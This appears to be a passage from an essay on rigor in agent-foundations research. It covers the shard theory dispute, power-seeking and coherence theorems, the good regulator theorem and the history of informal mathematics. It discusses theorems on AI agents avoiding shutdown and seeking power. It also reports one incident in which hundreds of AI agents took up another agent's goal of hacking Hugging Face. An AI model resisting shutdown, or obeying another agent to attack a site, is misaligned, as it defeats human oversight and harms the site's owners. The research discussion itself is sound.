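It is harder to say how Kosoy would discover that an attainable guarantee was the wrong one to want. She starts with plausible assumptions, builds a theory, and checks whether it is rich, explanatory, useful and connected to other knowledge. She defends expected utility this way, giving more weight to the economics and control theory built on it than to the theorems that derive it from axioms. But this check takes decades, and a theory can be rich and well connected without being about agents. *Scrying, Modeling, and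 Nerdsnipe* makes a similar complaint about academic learning theory, where Kosoy gets many of her tools.

In 2023 Kosoy wrote that most of the work remained to be done. She has since coauthored regret bounds for agents whose models give a set of probability distributions for each decision, which is her way of handling a world too complicated to describe fully. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she writes that her research group aims to prove that methods for aligning AI work under "clear, well-defined assumptions".

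### The argument over shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, an informal account of how training shapes motives, in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). In one of their examples, a person sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to this, such as deciding to visit the friend. If this happens often enough, it produces a "shard" of friendship, an influence on decisions that becomes active only in some situations. Pope and Turner think human values consist of such shards, and Turner expects something similar in AI systems trained with rewards.

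In 2023 Turner used these ideas to criticize a formal result by Krakovna and Kramar. Earlier theorems had shown that under most possible goals the best strategy keeps options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. But engineers do not choose goals at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considers only goals for which the agent's behavior in training would have been the best possible, and assumes that the agent has learned one of them, each with equal probability. It then considers a new situation in which the agent can choose to shut down and cannot return to anything it saw in training.

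The proof depends on swapping rewards. It starts with a goal that makes shutdown the best choice, such as one where shutdown is worth 5 and everything else is worth 0. The value of shutdown is then swapped with that of a state the agent can visit repeatedly. That state is now worth 5 on every visit and shutdown is worth 0, so a patient agent avoids shutdown. The swap affects only states that the agent never saw in training, so the new goal fits the training just as well. If there are *n* states to swap with, every goal that favors shutdown corresponds to *n* different goals that favor avoiding it. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals therefore favor avoiding shutdown, which is 90% when *n* is 9.

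Turner objected to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that agents learn a goal of this sort. He pointed to an experiment with an AI mouse. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze, and in testing it could be anywhere. Countless goals fit that training, including one that rewards only the bottom-left square in every new maze, so the assumption predicts almost nothing about where the mouse will go. Turner thought the mouse would develop motivations connected to whatever had accompanied reward. He defended this informal account by saying that "it's better to be informal and right than to be formal and wrong". He predicted in advance that the mouse would tend to head for the top right and search for cheese more once it got there, and it did.

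Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, answered that when people are informal "it's hard to tell whether you are right". Turner had not defined "motivations", so she could not tell whether he was contradicting her. What he called motivations seemed to her to be goals that fit the training, in a somewhat broader sense than the paper's. She had already asked him what kind of mathematical object a shard is, such as a policy or a utility function that applies only in some contexts. She wanted definitions and exact claims, but was not asking him to spend hundreds of hours proving theorems. She also thought it a bad sign that someone outside his team had written the clearest summary of shard theory.

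Turner replied that only his hypothesis was informal. Anyone could check the prediction by watching the mouse. He agreed that shard theory needed more precision, and said he had started the maze project partly to get it.

Turner was right that a vague theory can inspire a testable prediction. But he got from shard theory to his prediction by intuition, so the mouse's behavior is weaker evidence for the theory than it would be if the theory clearly implied the prediction. If the mouse had ignored the corner, a supporter could have said that some other shard was stronger, and the theory would not have ruled that out.

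The two of them had no precise way to settle whether a "motivation" is a goal. The theorem was much easier to argue about because Turner could say exactly which assumption he rejected. He also thought at first that nothing in the paper excluded language models in the last stage of training. Then someone pointed out that this stage usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which the paper's setup does not have, and he agreed that the theorem would not apply in that case.

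The exchange also includes a warning about formalizing early. Turner had worked on the earlier theorems that Krakovna and Kramar built on, and he said he regretted every one of the thousands of hours he had spent on them. He had come to believe that a reward function is a poor definition of what a trained system wants, and that the papers made readers worse at thinking about real systems, though he did not think the proofs were wrong. If he was right, the error was in the definition, and precision did not prevent it. Shard theory has not clearly done better by staying informal. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* describes it as incomplete rather than wrong, and suggests that its uses so far have caused more mistakes than progress.

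### What needs a proof and what needs only a definition

People who ask for more formality often want to expose hidden assumptions, make it possible to settle disagreements, and let others build on a result. Some of these benefits do not require a proof.

A precise statement is usually enough to make a disagreement decidable, and Krakovna would have been satisfied with one. A single counterexample can refute an exact claim, as the two doors example rules out a regret bound for every world. A proof is needed to establish that a claim holds in infinitely many cases. Many disputes in agent foundations are far from needing a proof, because the participants do not yet know whether they disagree.

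Writing a definition exposes some hidden assumptions. For example, anyone who reads AIXI's formula can see that the agent has unlimited computing power, and *Modeling versus Implementation* gives this transparency as a reason to like such models. But people don't state assumptions they don't know they are making. The cut-and-choose theorem requires that the values of the pieces add up, but its statement omits this, and we notice the omission only in the proof. Even a failed proof can reveal such an assumption, but only a complete proof guarantees that we have found them all.

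Researchers can start building on a result once it is stated precisely, though they eventually need a proof. Jaffe and Quinn describe a respectable kind of mathematics in which people show that if *A* is true, then *X*, *Y* and *Z* follow. In 1993, *A* might have been the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had yet proved. This works as long as *A* is stated exactly. Soares complained that adding more researchers to an alignment program doesn't help much, and Kosoy answers that her program has many problems that people could work on in parallel.

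Unproved results become risky when an argument depends on many of them. If each of 20 results has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are true is only 36%. Researchers can keep track of which conjectures they are relying on when their field has three or four, but when it has hundreds, most of them need to be proved.

Much of the benefit of formalizing a claim comes before anyone proves it. A commenter on *A brief case for theorems* notes that stating the theorem, or setting up the smaller results that lead to it, can be most of the work. It is reasonable to ask researchers for that much early, even if they have no idea how to prove the result.

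A proof, however early, also leaves open whether its assumptions hold. Kosoy's own example is a security system that is proven safe but whose user picks a birthday as the password. The proof assumes that nobody can guess the password, and someone still has to check that this is true.

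## The case that theorems also need tests outside mathematics

Some critics of agent foundations care more about how its researchers would find out that a correct theorem describes the wrong thing than about when they prove theorems. These critics want experiments on people and on existing AI systems.

### The argument over experiments

Alex Altair started the fullest public exchange on whether theorems also need tests outside mathematics in August 2025 with *Agent foundations*. People often asked him what experiments he planned, which to him was like being asked why he hadn't soldered a prototype. He spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems, and he wrote that he had never once thought "what I need now is to run an experiment".

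Altair relies on theory rather than experiments partly because the powerful agents he worries about don't exist yet, and building one to see what happens could be fatal. He accepts that other kinds of AI safety research can learn from experiments on current models, but he thinks those models don't display what he is trying to understand. He also thinks he has enough data. Chemists needed laboratories because everyday experience is compatible with countless theories of matter, but Altair has spent decades among agents and believes he needs to make sense of what he has already seen. He compares his subject to computation, which people could study without caring what the machines were made of, and he doubts that experiments helped Alan Turing with his 1936 paper.

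An anonymous commenter on the post, who does not work in AI safety, argued that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated part of the world, a vast number of similar-looking models fail to, and that they can't be told apart by their elegance. People remember the abstract theories that turned out to describe reality and forget the rest, so the famous successes are a selected sample. Computation may be a lucky exception among the many intuitive notions that people have tried to formalize. Theories of agency can be tested on humans, who are at least sometimes agents, and on AI models, which are easy to experiment with. If a theory has no implications for either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first very powerful AI, which may be much messier than the agents in the theory.

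Another commenter, aysja, answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that both methods should be judged by the value of their successes. Aysja thought a very large share of scientific progress had come from armchair concepts such as information theory, Galileo's instantaneous velocity and Einstein's account of simultaneity. The anonymous commenter replied that these ideas lasted because scientists later tested them, corrected the flawed versions and threw out the bad ones.

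The history does not clearly favor either of them. Altair's examples include cosmologists, who cannot rerun the origin of the universe, and nuclear physicists, who got chain reactions mostly right on the first attempt. But cosmologists had telescopes, and the physicists had measured how neutrons behave before they built a reactor. Two commenters also doubted the Turing example, arguing that Turing was trying to settle a question in pure logic, and Altair admitted that he wasn't confident of the history.

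Altair's position in his replies was more moderate than the post had suggested. By "experiments" he meant things like training a model, and he said he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. After a little over three years he did not have a theory that made strong claims, so there was nothing to check yet. Once he has one, he wants it to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. He and his critics therefore agree that a theory of agents must eventually be tested, but they disagree about how long to wait. Nate Showell, who compared the field to string theory, thought the wait had already been too long. He said he would like to see such predictions, and that the field's persistent failure to produce any had made him doubt that its idealized models were relevant.

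How long is reasonable depends on what sort of thing agency is, and people change their minds about that. The anonymous commenter quoted an old argument by the researcher Richard Ngo, who had warned against treating intelligence like planetary motion. Ngo had said that sociologists studying happiness could waste years on elegant equations with unjustified simplifications. He then commented in the thread that his position had changed dramatically, and that he now thought even sociology and ethics should be treated much more like physics. Mateusz Bagiński took a middle position. He said a theory of agents might resemble the theory of computation, or it might resemble the study of complex systems, where people can prove some neat results but have to observe or simulate the rest. He didn't think anyone could know which in advance.

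Cole Wyeth predicted that language models, without any extra training, would do reasonably well at predicting sequences drawn from the universal distribution, the weighting that AIXI uses to favor worlds with short programs. Apparently they do, though the evidence is very loose, as he acknowledged. Someone who had never heard of AIXI might also expect a good predictor to spot simple patterns, so the result would be more impressive if it had contradicted what everyone else believed.

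The complaint came up again in a later post, *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*. One of its examples is the work of Andrew Critch, who began with the everyday idea of a boundary, such as the one an employee keeps between work and private life, and formalized it with a tool from probability theory called a Markov blanket. The post praised the everyday version but raised the concern that the mathematics might give an approximate idea more precision than was justified. A commenter listed experiments that nobody seemed to be doing, such as testing whether ChatGPT uses anything like logical induction when it computes an answer, or looking for the "shards" of shard theory inside a trained model. In most of the papers the commenter had seen, researchers asked chatbots what they would do in famous decision puzzles, which requires no mathematical theory of agency. The commenter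 thought it would be exciting either to succeed at such experiments or to learn why the mathematics doesn't help.

Others objected that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that does not exist, and that a future AI might invent an entirely different kind of AI. Both points limit what anyone can learn from current models, but experiments on those models can still show that a theory of all agents is wrong, because such a theory should cover the agents we already have.

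### What experiments add to proofs

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind divides rigor into three kinds in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026). Conceptual rigor means making terms and assumptions clear. Epistemic rigor means having good standards for establishing knowledge, and includes both mathematical proof and controlled experiment. Operational rigor means building systems that reliably meet a measured standard when people use them.

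Nguyen thinks modern AI has advanced mostly through operational rigor, in which engineers choose a benchmark and improve the score, often without knowing why their methods work. He does not think they can align highly capable AI this way, because alignment also concerns what a system must never do, and designers have to know whether it will keep its intended objectives in situations unlike its training. For that they need conceptual and epistemic rigor.

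This supports Altair's choice of subject, but it also supports his critics, because a field that only proves theorems is using half of epistemic rigor. Theories of AI need the other half, testing, even though, as Nguyen points out, mathematics and code specify a neural network completely, whereas the equations of physics only approximate material objects. In practice, the networks are so complicated, and their data so messy, that theorists have to make simplifying assumptions, which somebody then has to check.

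People can misinterpret experiments as well as theorems. In one of Nguyen's examples, image classifiers are much more likely to recognize a cow on grass than on a beach. Anyone who took a high score on ordinary photographs to mean that the classifier could recognize cows would have misinterpreted the result.

Three well-known results about agents are mathematically correct, but people took each to show much more than it does. It helps to ask what an experiment would have added in each case.

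### Coherence theorems

One of the anonymous commenter's challenges to Altair was a question about coherence arguments, which AI safety researchers have used for more than fifteen years. They usually argue that an agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility will sometimes pursue a "dominated" strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. A sufficiently advanced AI would not do that, they reason, so it will behave like an expected utility maximizer. Many writers then inferred that it would probably acquire resources and resist being shut down. They called the first step a theorem or a family of theorems.

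Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, went through the theorems that people cited and found that none of them establishes that step. The most famous is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences among lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
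- Transitivity: if the agent likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *Y* at least as much as *Z*, it likes *X* at least as much as *Z*.
- Independence: if the agent prefers *X* to *Y*, it still prefers *X* after we mix both with the same chance of *Z*.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers *X* to *Y* and *Y* to *Z*, some mixture of *X* and *Z* is better than *Y* and some mixture is worse.

According to the theorem, we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. The theorem does not involve dominated strategies. The other results on Thornley's list fall short in different ways.

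| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Savage's theorem and the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | Any mention of dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can end up accepting bets that guarantee a loss | Any restriction on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Preferences and dominated strategies |
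| The complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that give every circumstance a positive chance | An argument for completeness and transitivity, which the theorem assumes |

Completeness is the axiom that matters most here. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. It probably wouldn't, and in that case she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

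A well-known argument holds that such gaps are costly. Suppose she starts with the egg and a dollar, and someone offers her the album for both. She has no preference, so she may agree. He then offers her the egg alone for the album, and she may agree again. She would then have lost a dollar, even though she knew about both offers from the start. Philosophers call this a money pump.

Thornley answers that the agent can follow a rule of never taking something she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. She loses nothing by following the rule, because she does not prefer the egg to the album.

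Thornley proves that the rule never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she plans ahead. To make her do so, the rule would have to forbid an option that she prefers to everything else still available. But it forbids an option only if she earlier turned down something she likes more. Since her preferences are transitive, she would prefer what she turned down to everything still available, and if she had planned ahead she would never have turned it down.

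*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts this reply and credits Petersen with formalizing it further in 2023. Defenders of completeness can point to a careful case by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022. But his arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. He was also arguing about what rationality requires of an agent, which doesn't settle whether engineers will build agents that meet those requirements.

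One commenter thought that Thornley's title was wrong and offered a coherence theorem as a counterexample. Suppose an agent puts a price on every swap between possible worlds, and nobody can pump money out of it. If it would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, then it would not also pay to go from 3 back to 1, because anyone could then lead it around the circle and collect three payments. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but it rules out only cycles, which is much less than showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. The commenter also argued that an English summary of a theorem always leaves out some assumptions, often because they are built into the notation. That is true, and the commenter's own theorem assumes completeness by giving every swap a price. But it is strange to leave that assumption out of an argument about whether advanced AI will have complete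 preferences.

The two agreed on nearly all the mathematics by the end. The commenter had long held that coherence theorems cannot make the case for AI risk by themselves, because someone also has to explain why the AI would have goals. The term "coherence theorem" is still in use. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (John Wentworth, 2024) proves a modest result of this kind for a world in which the outcome of every action is certain, and *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents von Neumann and Morgenstern's result as the classical coherence theorem.

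Thornley says that people only had to look up the theorems to find the error. That seems right, but finding it took more than a decade. An experiment could have shown whether a particular AI has preferential gaps. The experimenter would find two options between which the AI has no clear preference, improve one slightly, and see whether its choices change. But this would not have revealed what the theorems prove. If the AI had turned out to have no gaps, people would probably have cited the theorems with even more confidence.

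It is also unclear how much we could learn by testing the conclusion experimentally. A robot that walks in circles forever maximizes a utility function that gives a high score to walking in circles. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues more generally that we can infer little from coherence alone about which goals an advanced AI will pursue. Before testing whether an AI is a utility maximizer, researchers would have to specify which utility functions count.

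### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. People have often cited it as a proof that anything that controls its surroundings well, such as a brain, must contain a model of them.

In the theorem, a system is in one of several states, and a regulator responds to the state. The state and the response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby count regulation as good when the outcome varies little, which they measure by its entropy,

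*H* = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*),

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same. They prove that the simplest of the best possible regulators gives one definite response to each state. In mathematical language, its response is a function of the state, and this function is what they call a model.

Suppose a heater keeps a room at exactly 20 degrees if it is set to high in cold weather, low in mild weather and off in warm weather. If another setting would also produce 20 degrees in mild weather, a regulator could choose between the two by tossing a coin and still be perfect, but the theorem excludes such a regulator as unnecessarily complicated. This leaves a list that matches each kind of weather to one setting, and the paper's definition counts that list as a model of the weather.

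Now put the heater in a deep cellar that stays at 12 degrees whatever the weather, as long as nobody turns the heater on. The simplest perfect regulator is a heater that is always off. "Always off" is also a function of the weather, so the heater still counts as a model. (A heater that kept the cellar at a steady 50 degrees would do just as well, since entropy does not depend on which temperature it is.)

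This case involves an error of definition as well as one of interpretation. The exact definition of "model" is far weaker than the ordinary idea, and readers who relied on the title assumed the ordinary meaning. An experiment would not have exposed this, because even a superb thermostat with nothing inside that anyone would call a model would have satisfied the definition, so it could not have been a counterexample. Someone had to read the proof and check what "model" meant in it.

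Wentworth did so in 2021 and suggested a repair. His regulator has to decide what to remember before it learns which of many tasks it will face, so one fixed response to each state isn't enough. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also relies on a variety of tasks, and it proves something much closer to what people had wanted from Conant and Ashby.

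Richens and colleagues consider an agent in a world with finitely many states. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state. The agent can pursue many goals of up to *n* steps, and for each one its chance of success is at least some fixed fraction of the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who observes the agent's choices can estimate the probabilities of moving between states, with an error that shrinks toward zero as *n* grows.

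The method resembles offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever releases a ball 70% of the time. We ask the agent to pull it ten times and let it choose between two goals, getting more than *k* balls or getting at most *k*. When *k* is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance, so a good agent chooses that. When *k* is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so it switches. From the switch at 7 out of 10, we can infer that the agent's behavior fits a probability of about 0.7, and more pulls would give a more exact figure. The method does not work on agents that pursue only immediate results.

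This is a much better theorem, but the word "contain" is still easy to misread. The result is about what we can recover from an agent's choices. An enormous table listing the right choice for every goal would qualify, even though an engineer might not be able to point to any part of it as the model. Careful reading is again enough to see this.

We can't learn from reading whether any actual AI system succeeds at a wide enough range of goals for the theorem to apply, but experiments can help. Richens and colleagues tried their method on agents in a small simulated world. It recovered the probabilities fairly well even when the agents failed at some goals, which the theorem had not guaranteed. No comparable experiment could test Conant and Ashby's theorem, because every outcome would be consistent with it.

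### The power-seeking theorem

Before he worked on shard theory, Alex Turner proved the best-known theorem about AI and power. He and several colleagues published it in 2021 in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In the paper, the agent can see the whole state of its world, each state has a reward, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

Suppose such an agent can either shut down for good or enter a hall and settle in one of two rooms. If it is patient, it cares almost only about its final state. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so entering the hall is optimal in the other four. The theorem generalizes this. If the options that follow one choice include a copy of the options that follow another, then for any assignment of rewards, at least as many of its rearrangements favor the choice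 with more options as favor the other. Shutting down usually leaves an agent with very few options, so most reward functions favor avoiding it.

Some readers took this as a proof that advanced AI will seek power, a core argument for AI risk. But the paper warned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that its results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli the next year, repeated that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal and considered a range of other ways an AI might make decisions.

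"Most reward functions" also means something very different from "most AI systems". Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes three claims that people often conflate. The first is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will pursue power. The third, which is much stronger, is that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that Turner's theorem doesn't establish the third claim, which the argument for catastrophe needs.

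Thorstad's distinctions come from reading and thinking, and they are enough to show that the theorem does not prove what some people said it did, but they do not settle whether trained systems will seek power. Turner and Ngo had argued about that question years earlier. Ngo said the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be absurdly complex, and that studying it was a poor way to learn about skill. He called a perfect policy a cheat sheet that happens to look like skill in very simple cases. He also expected a neural network trained on a random reward to get stuck early and never develop anything like a goal.

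Turner compared his theorem to a physicist's spherical cow, a simplification to which people could add realistic details later. Ngo replied that this cow had infinite weight, so what seemed to be a prediction that it would roll downhill was really that it would swallow the hill. Turner eventually wrote that Ngo had been right, and that his own work had been much less useful because he hadn't listened. He still thought the theorems revealed something about an agent's internal goals, if it has any, but not about the rewards people train it on.

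Ngo ran no experiment before objecting, but he drew on knowledge of how neural networks train, which cannot be derived from the theorem. Turner's maze experiment is a small example of the kind of evidence that was missing, since only experiments and experience with training reveal habits like the mouse's.

In a quick test, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. He took this as evidence that language models understand enough about human values not to pursue a badly stated goal at any cost. But the answer is weak evidence about what they will do. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, which came from another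 AI agent, not a human.

A more informative experiment would stay closer to the theorem. Researchers could train many agents in the same simulated world, each with the rewards arranged differently, and count how many learn to avoid shutdown. In the world with the hall and two rooms, two thirds of optimal agents would avoid it. If the share of trained agents were well below or above that, the difference would show how much the training process matters, at least in that world.

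## Mathematics that succeeded before it was made rigorous

Mathematicians and physicists have often reached correct results by arguments they could not justify. Defenders of informal theorizing cite this history as evidence that rigor can wait, but it supports them only if we know how people could tell they were right. James Glimm, who answered Jaffe and Quinn in the same collection as Atiyah, thought mathematicians would need new sources of data, such as computer experiments, if they wanted to speculate much more. Calculus, the delta function, mirror symmetry and Turing's definition of computation each had an independent check, though not all of the same kind.

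### Infinitesimals and Euler's sum

Gottfried Leibniz based his version of calculus on infinitesimals, which are quantities smaller than any ordinary positive number but not zero. To find how fast *x*² grows, we increase *x* by an infinitesimal *dx* and divide the change in *x*² by *dx*:

((*x* + *dx*)² − *x*²)/*dx* = (2*x* *dx* + *dx*²)/*dx* = 2*x* + *dx*.

We then drop the leftover *dx* because it is negligible, and the answer is 2*x*.

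The philosopher George Berkeley attacked this kind of reasoning in *The Analyst* (1734). If *dx* is zero, we can't divide by it, and if it isn't, then 2*x* + *dx* is not 2*x*. In Isaac Newton's version the increments vanish at the end, and Berkeley mocked them as "the ghosts of departed quantities". But he did not dispute the answers. He thought that mathematicians made errors that happened to cancel, and that a true conclusion does not excuse a bad argument.

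He was right about the argument, but mathematicians still had good reasons to trust the answers. Anyone could test the rule with arithmetic. It gives *x*² a slope of 6 at *x* = 3, and raising *x* from 3 to 3.001 raises *x*² by 0.006001, which is 6.001 times the change in *x*. Calculus also agreed with older proofs. It gives 1/3 for the area under *x*² between 0 and 1, which also follows from a theorem about parabolas that Archimedes had proved without infinitesimals. And astronomers used calculus to make predictions that could have failed. In November 1758 Alexis Clairaut predicted that Halley's comet would pass closest to the sun around the middle of the next April, give or take a month, and it did so on March 13.

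Mathematicians repaired the argument in the nineteenth century by using limits, as in the ε-δ definition of the derivative. For an ordinary nonzero change *h*, the ratio is 2*x* + *h*, which is within ε of 2*x* whenever |*h*| < ε. This avoids both dividing by zero and discarding the term *h*.

In the 1960s Abraham Robinson showed that infinitesimals could be made rigorous by constructing a larger number system that contains them. In this system 2*x* + *dx* never equals 2*x*, but 2*x* is the ordinary number closest to it. Robinson defined the slope as that closest ordinary number, so dropping the *dx*, the step that Berkeley ridiculed, becomes a kind of rounding.

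Both repairs kept the old answers, as we would expect if two centuries of calculations and predictions had already eliminated most of the wrong ones. But such checks cover only the cases people try. Even Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who did much of the work on limits, published a false theorem about infinite sums of functions.

Leonhard Euler took a larger risk when he found the sum

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

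which had defeated mathematicians for decades. Even its approximate value was hard to get, because the first thousand terms add up to only 1.6439. Euler rewrote the sum as another one that settles down much faster, and calculated 1.644934. Then, in 1735, he found an argument for the exact value.

If a polynomial equals 1 at *x* = 0, we can write it as a product with one factor for each root. For example, the polynomial with roots 2 and 5 is (1 − *x*/2)(1 − *x*/5). Euler applied this to sin *x*/*x*, which is not a polynomial but has an infinite series that looks like one:

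sin *x*/*x* = 1 − *x*²/6 + *x*⁴/120 − …

Its roots are π, −π, 2π, −2π and so on. Pairing each root with its negative, Euler wrote

sin *x*/*x* = (1 − *x*²/π²)(1 − *x*²/4π²)(1 − *x*²/9π²)…

When we multiply out the right-hand side, the coefficient of *x*² is −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/π². In the series it is −1/6. The two must be equal, so the sum is π²/6, which is 1.644934 to six decimal places.

Rules for polynomials do not always work for infinite series. The function *e*<sup>*x*²</sup> sin *x*/*x* has the same roots as sin *x*/*x* and also equals 1 at zero, but its coefficient of *x*² is 5/6. Euler's argument would then give −5π²/6, or about −8.2, as a sum of positive numbers. He had no proof that the rule he used worked for sin *x*/*x*.

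He did have the number he had already calculated. If Euler had tried one formula after another until something fit 1.644934, the match would have meant little, but his argument gave him only one formula to test. He also tried the method where he already knew the answer. Treating 1 − sin *x* as a polynomial gives

1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … = π/4,

which Leibniz had found by other means, and Euler took this as strong confirmation. He later gave other proofs of the sum.

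### Dirac's delta function

In the late 1920s the physicist Paul Dirac used an object that he wrote δ(*x*). It is zero everywhere except at *x* = 0, yet the total area under it is 1. No ordinary function is like this, because a single point has no width and so there is no area above it, however high the function goes. What made δ useful was the rule

∫ *f*(*x*) δ(*x*) *dx* = *f*(0),

which picks out the value of *f* at one point.

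Physicists use the delta function δ to represent a very strong force that lasts a very short time, such as the force of a bat hitting a ball. Usually only the total push matters, so they can treat the blow as taking no time.

A physicist who doubted a result could replace δ with a pulse centered at 0, of width *w* and height 1/*w*, which has an area of 1, and then make *w* small. If *f*(*x*) = 3 + *x*², the integral of *f* times the pulse is 3 + *w*²/12. That is 3.0008 when *w* is 0.1, and it approaches *f*(0) = 3 as the pulse narrows. The same test shows that δ cannot safely be squared, because the squared pulse has width *w* and height 1/*w*², so its area is 1/*w*, which grows without limit. Dirac called δ an "improper function" and restricted it to simple expressions where it clearly could not cause an inconsistency.

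Experiments were another check, since physicists used δ throughout quantum mechanics and the theory's predictions were excellent. But an experiment tests the whole theory at once, so a correct prediction can't show that every step behind it was sound. The mathematician John von Neumann supplied a more specific check. He thought δ failed even the looser standards of theoretical physics, and in 1932 he published a version of quantum mechanics without it. The physics stayed the same, so it had not depended on δ.

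In the 1940s Laurent Schwartz gave δ an exact definition as part of his theory of distributions. He did not try to give it a value at each point. He defined it as a rule that takes any sufficiently smooth function *f* and returns the number *f*(0). An ordinary function *g* also gives a rule of this kind, which takes *f* and returns ∫ *f*(*x*)*g*(*x*) *dx*, so the new theory includes the old functions. Schwartz defined the derivative of a rule *T* by

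*T*′(*f*) = −*T*(*f*′),

since that is what integration by parts gives for ordinary functions. (He considered only functions *f* that are zero outside some finite interval, so that nothing is left over at the ends.)

Now take the step function, which is 0 for negative *x* and 1 for positive *x*. By Schwartz's definition its derivative returns

−∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> *f*′(*x*) *dx* = *f*(0),

and so it is δ. Physicists had long treated δ as the slope of a sudden jump, and Schwartz could prove it. He also proved in 1954 that nobody can define multiplication for all distributions while keeping the usual rules of algebra and calculus, so people had been right to be wary of squaring δ.

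Armand Borel, who like Atiyah replied to Jaffe and Quinn, counted Dirac's delta function among the loose work that mathematicians later made rigorous. He saw this as evidence that mathematics corrects itself. It helped Schwartz a great deal that physicists had spent years finding out which manipulations of δ gave good answers, because he knew his definition had to allow them.

### Counting curves with string theory

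String theorists hold that the world has ten dimensions, six of them too small to see. The hidden dimensions could have many shapes, and one of the simplest candidates is the quintic threefold, the set of solutions to a degree-five equation in a space with four complex dimensions. Mathematicians wanted to know how many rational curves of each degree lie on it. A rational curve is one we can trace with polynomials in one variable, as *x* = *t*, *y* = *t*² traces a parabola. Rational curves of degree 1 are straight lines, and those of degree 2 are conics, such as circles and parabolas.

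In the nineteenth century Hermann Schubert calculated that a typical quintic threefold contains 2,875 lines. Sheldon Katz later found that it contains 609,250 conics. Counting the curves of degree 3 was much harder.

Physicists came to the problem because they suspected that the possible shapes come in pairs, now called mirrors, that look very different but produce the same physics. The quintic has 101 parameters of one kind and one of another, and its mirror has the two numbers swapped. Philip Candelas admits in SMRI's *Oxford University mathematicians Xenia de la Ossa and Philip Candelas in conversation* (2024) that the original argument for mirror pairs was weak. But when two of his students constructed thousands of shapes and plotted them by two numbers that a mirror would swap, the plot looked symmetric.

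If two shapes give the same physics, a calculation that is hopeless on one may be easy on the other. Candelas, de la Ossa and colleagues (1991), in *A Pair of Calabi-Yau Manifolds as an Exactly Soluble Superconformal Theory*, carried out the easy calculation on the mirror of the quintic. The result was a series that begins

5 + 2875*q* + 4,876,875*q*² + 8,564,575,000*q*³ + …

They argued that its coefficients count rational curves on the quintic itself. Write *n*<sub>1</sub>, *n*<sub>2</sub> and *n*<sub>3</sub> for the numbers of curves of degree 1, 2 and 3. A string can wrap around a line more than once, so lines also contribute to the later terms. According to the physicists, the coefficients of *q*, *q*² and *q*³ are *n*<sub>1</sub>, 8*n*<sub>2</sub> + *n*<sub>1</sub> and 27*n*<sub>3</sub> + *n*<sub>1</sub>. Therefore

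*n*<sub>1</sub> = 2875,

*n*<sub>2</sub> = (4,876,875 − 2875)/8 = 609,250,

*n*<sub>3</sub> = (8,564,575,000 − 2875)/27 = 317,206,375.

The argument had two large gaps. Nobody had proved that mirror symmetry was true, and Candelas and colleagues had assumed how much a wrapped curve contributes, adding that "we have not performed the computation". Their evidence for the assumption was that it gave the known numbers of lines and conics, and that the answers were whole numbers at every degree they tried, up to 10. At degree *k* they had to divide by *k*³, so a random whole number would have had only a one in 27 chance of dividing evenly at degree 3. The chance that random numbers would have done so at every degree up to 10 is less than one in ten billion billion.

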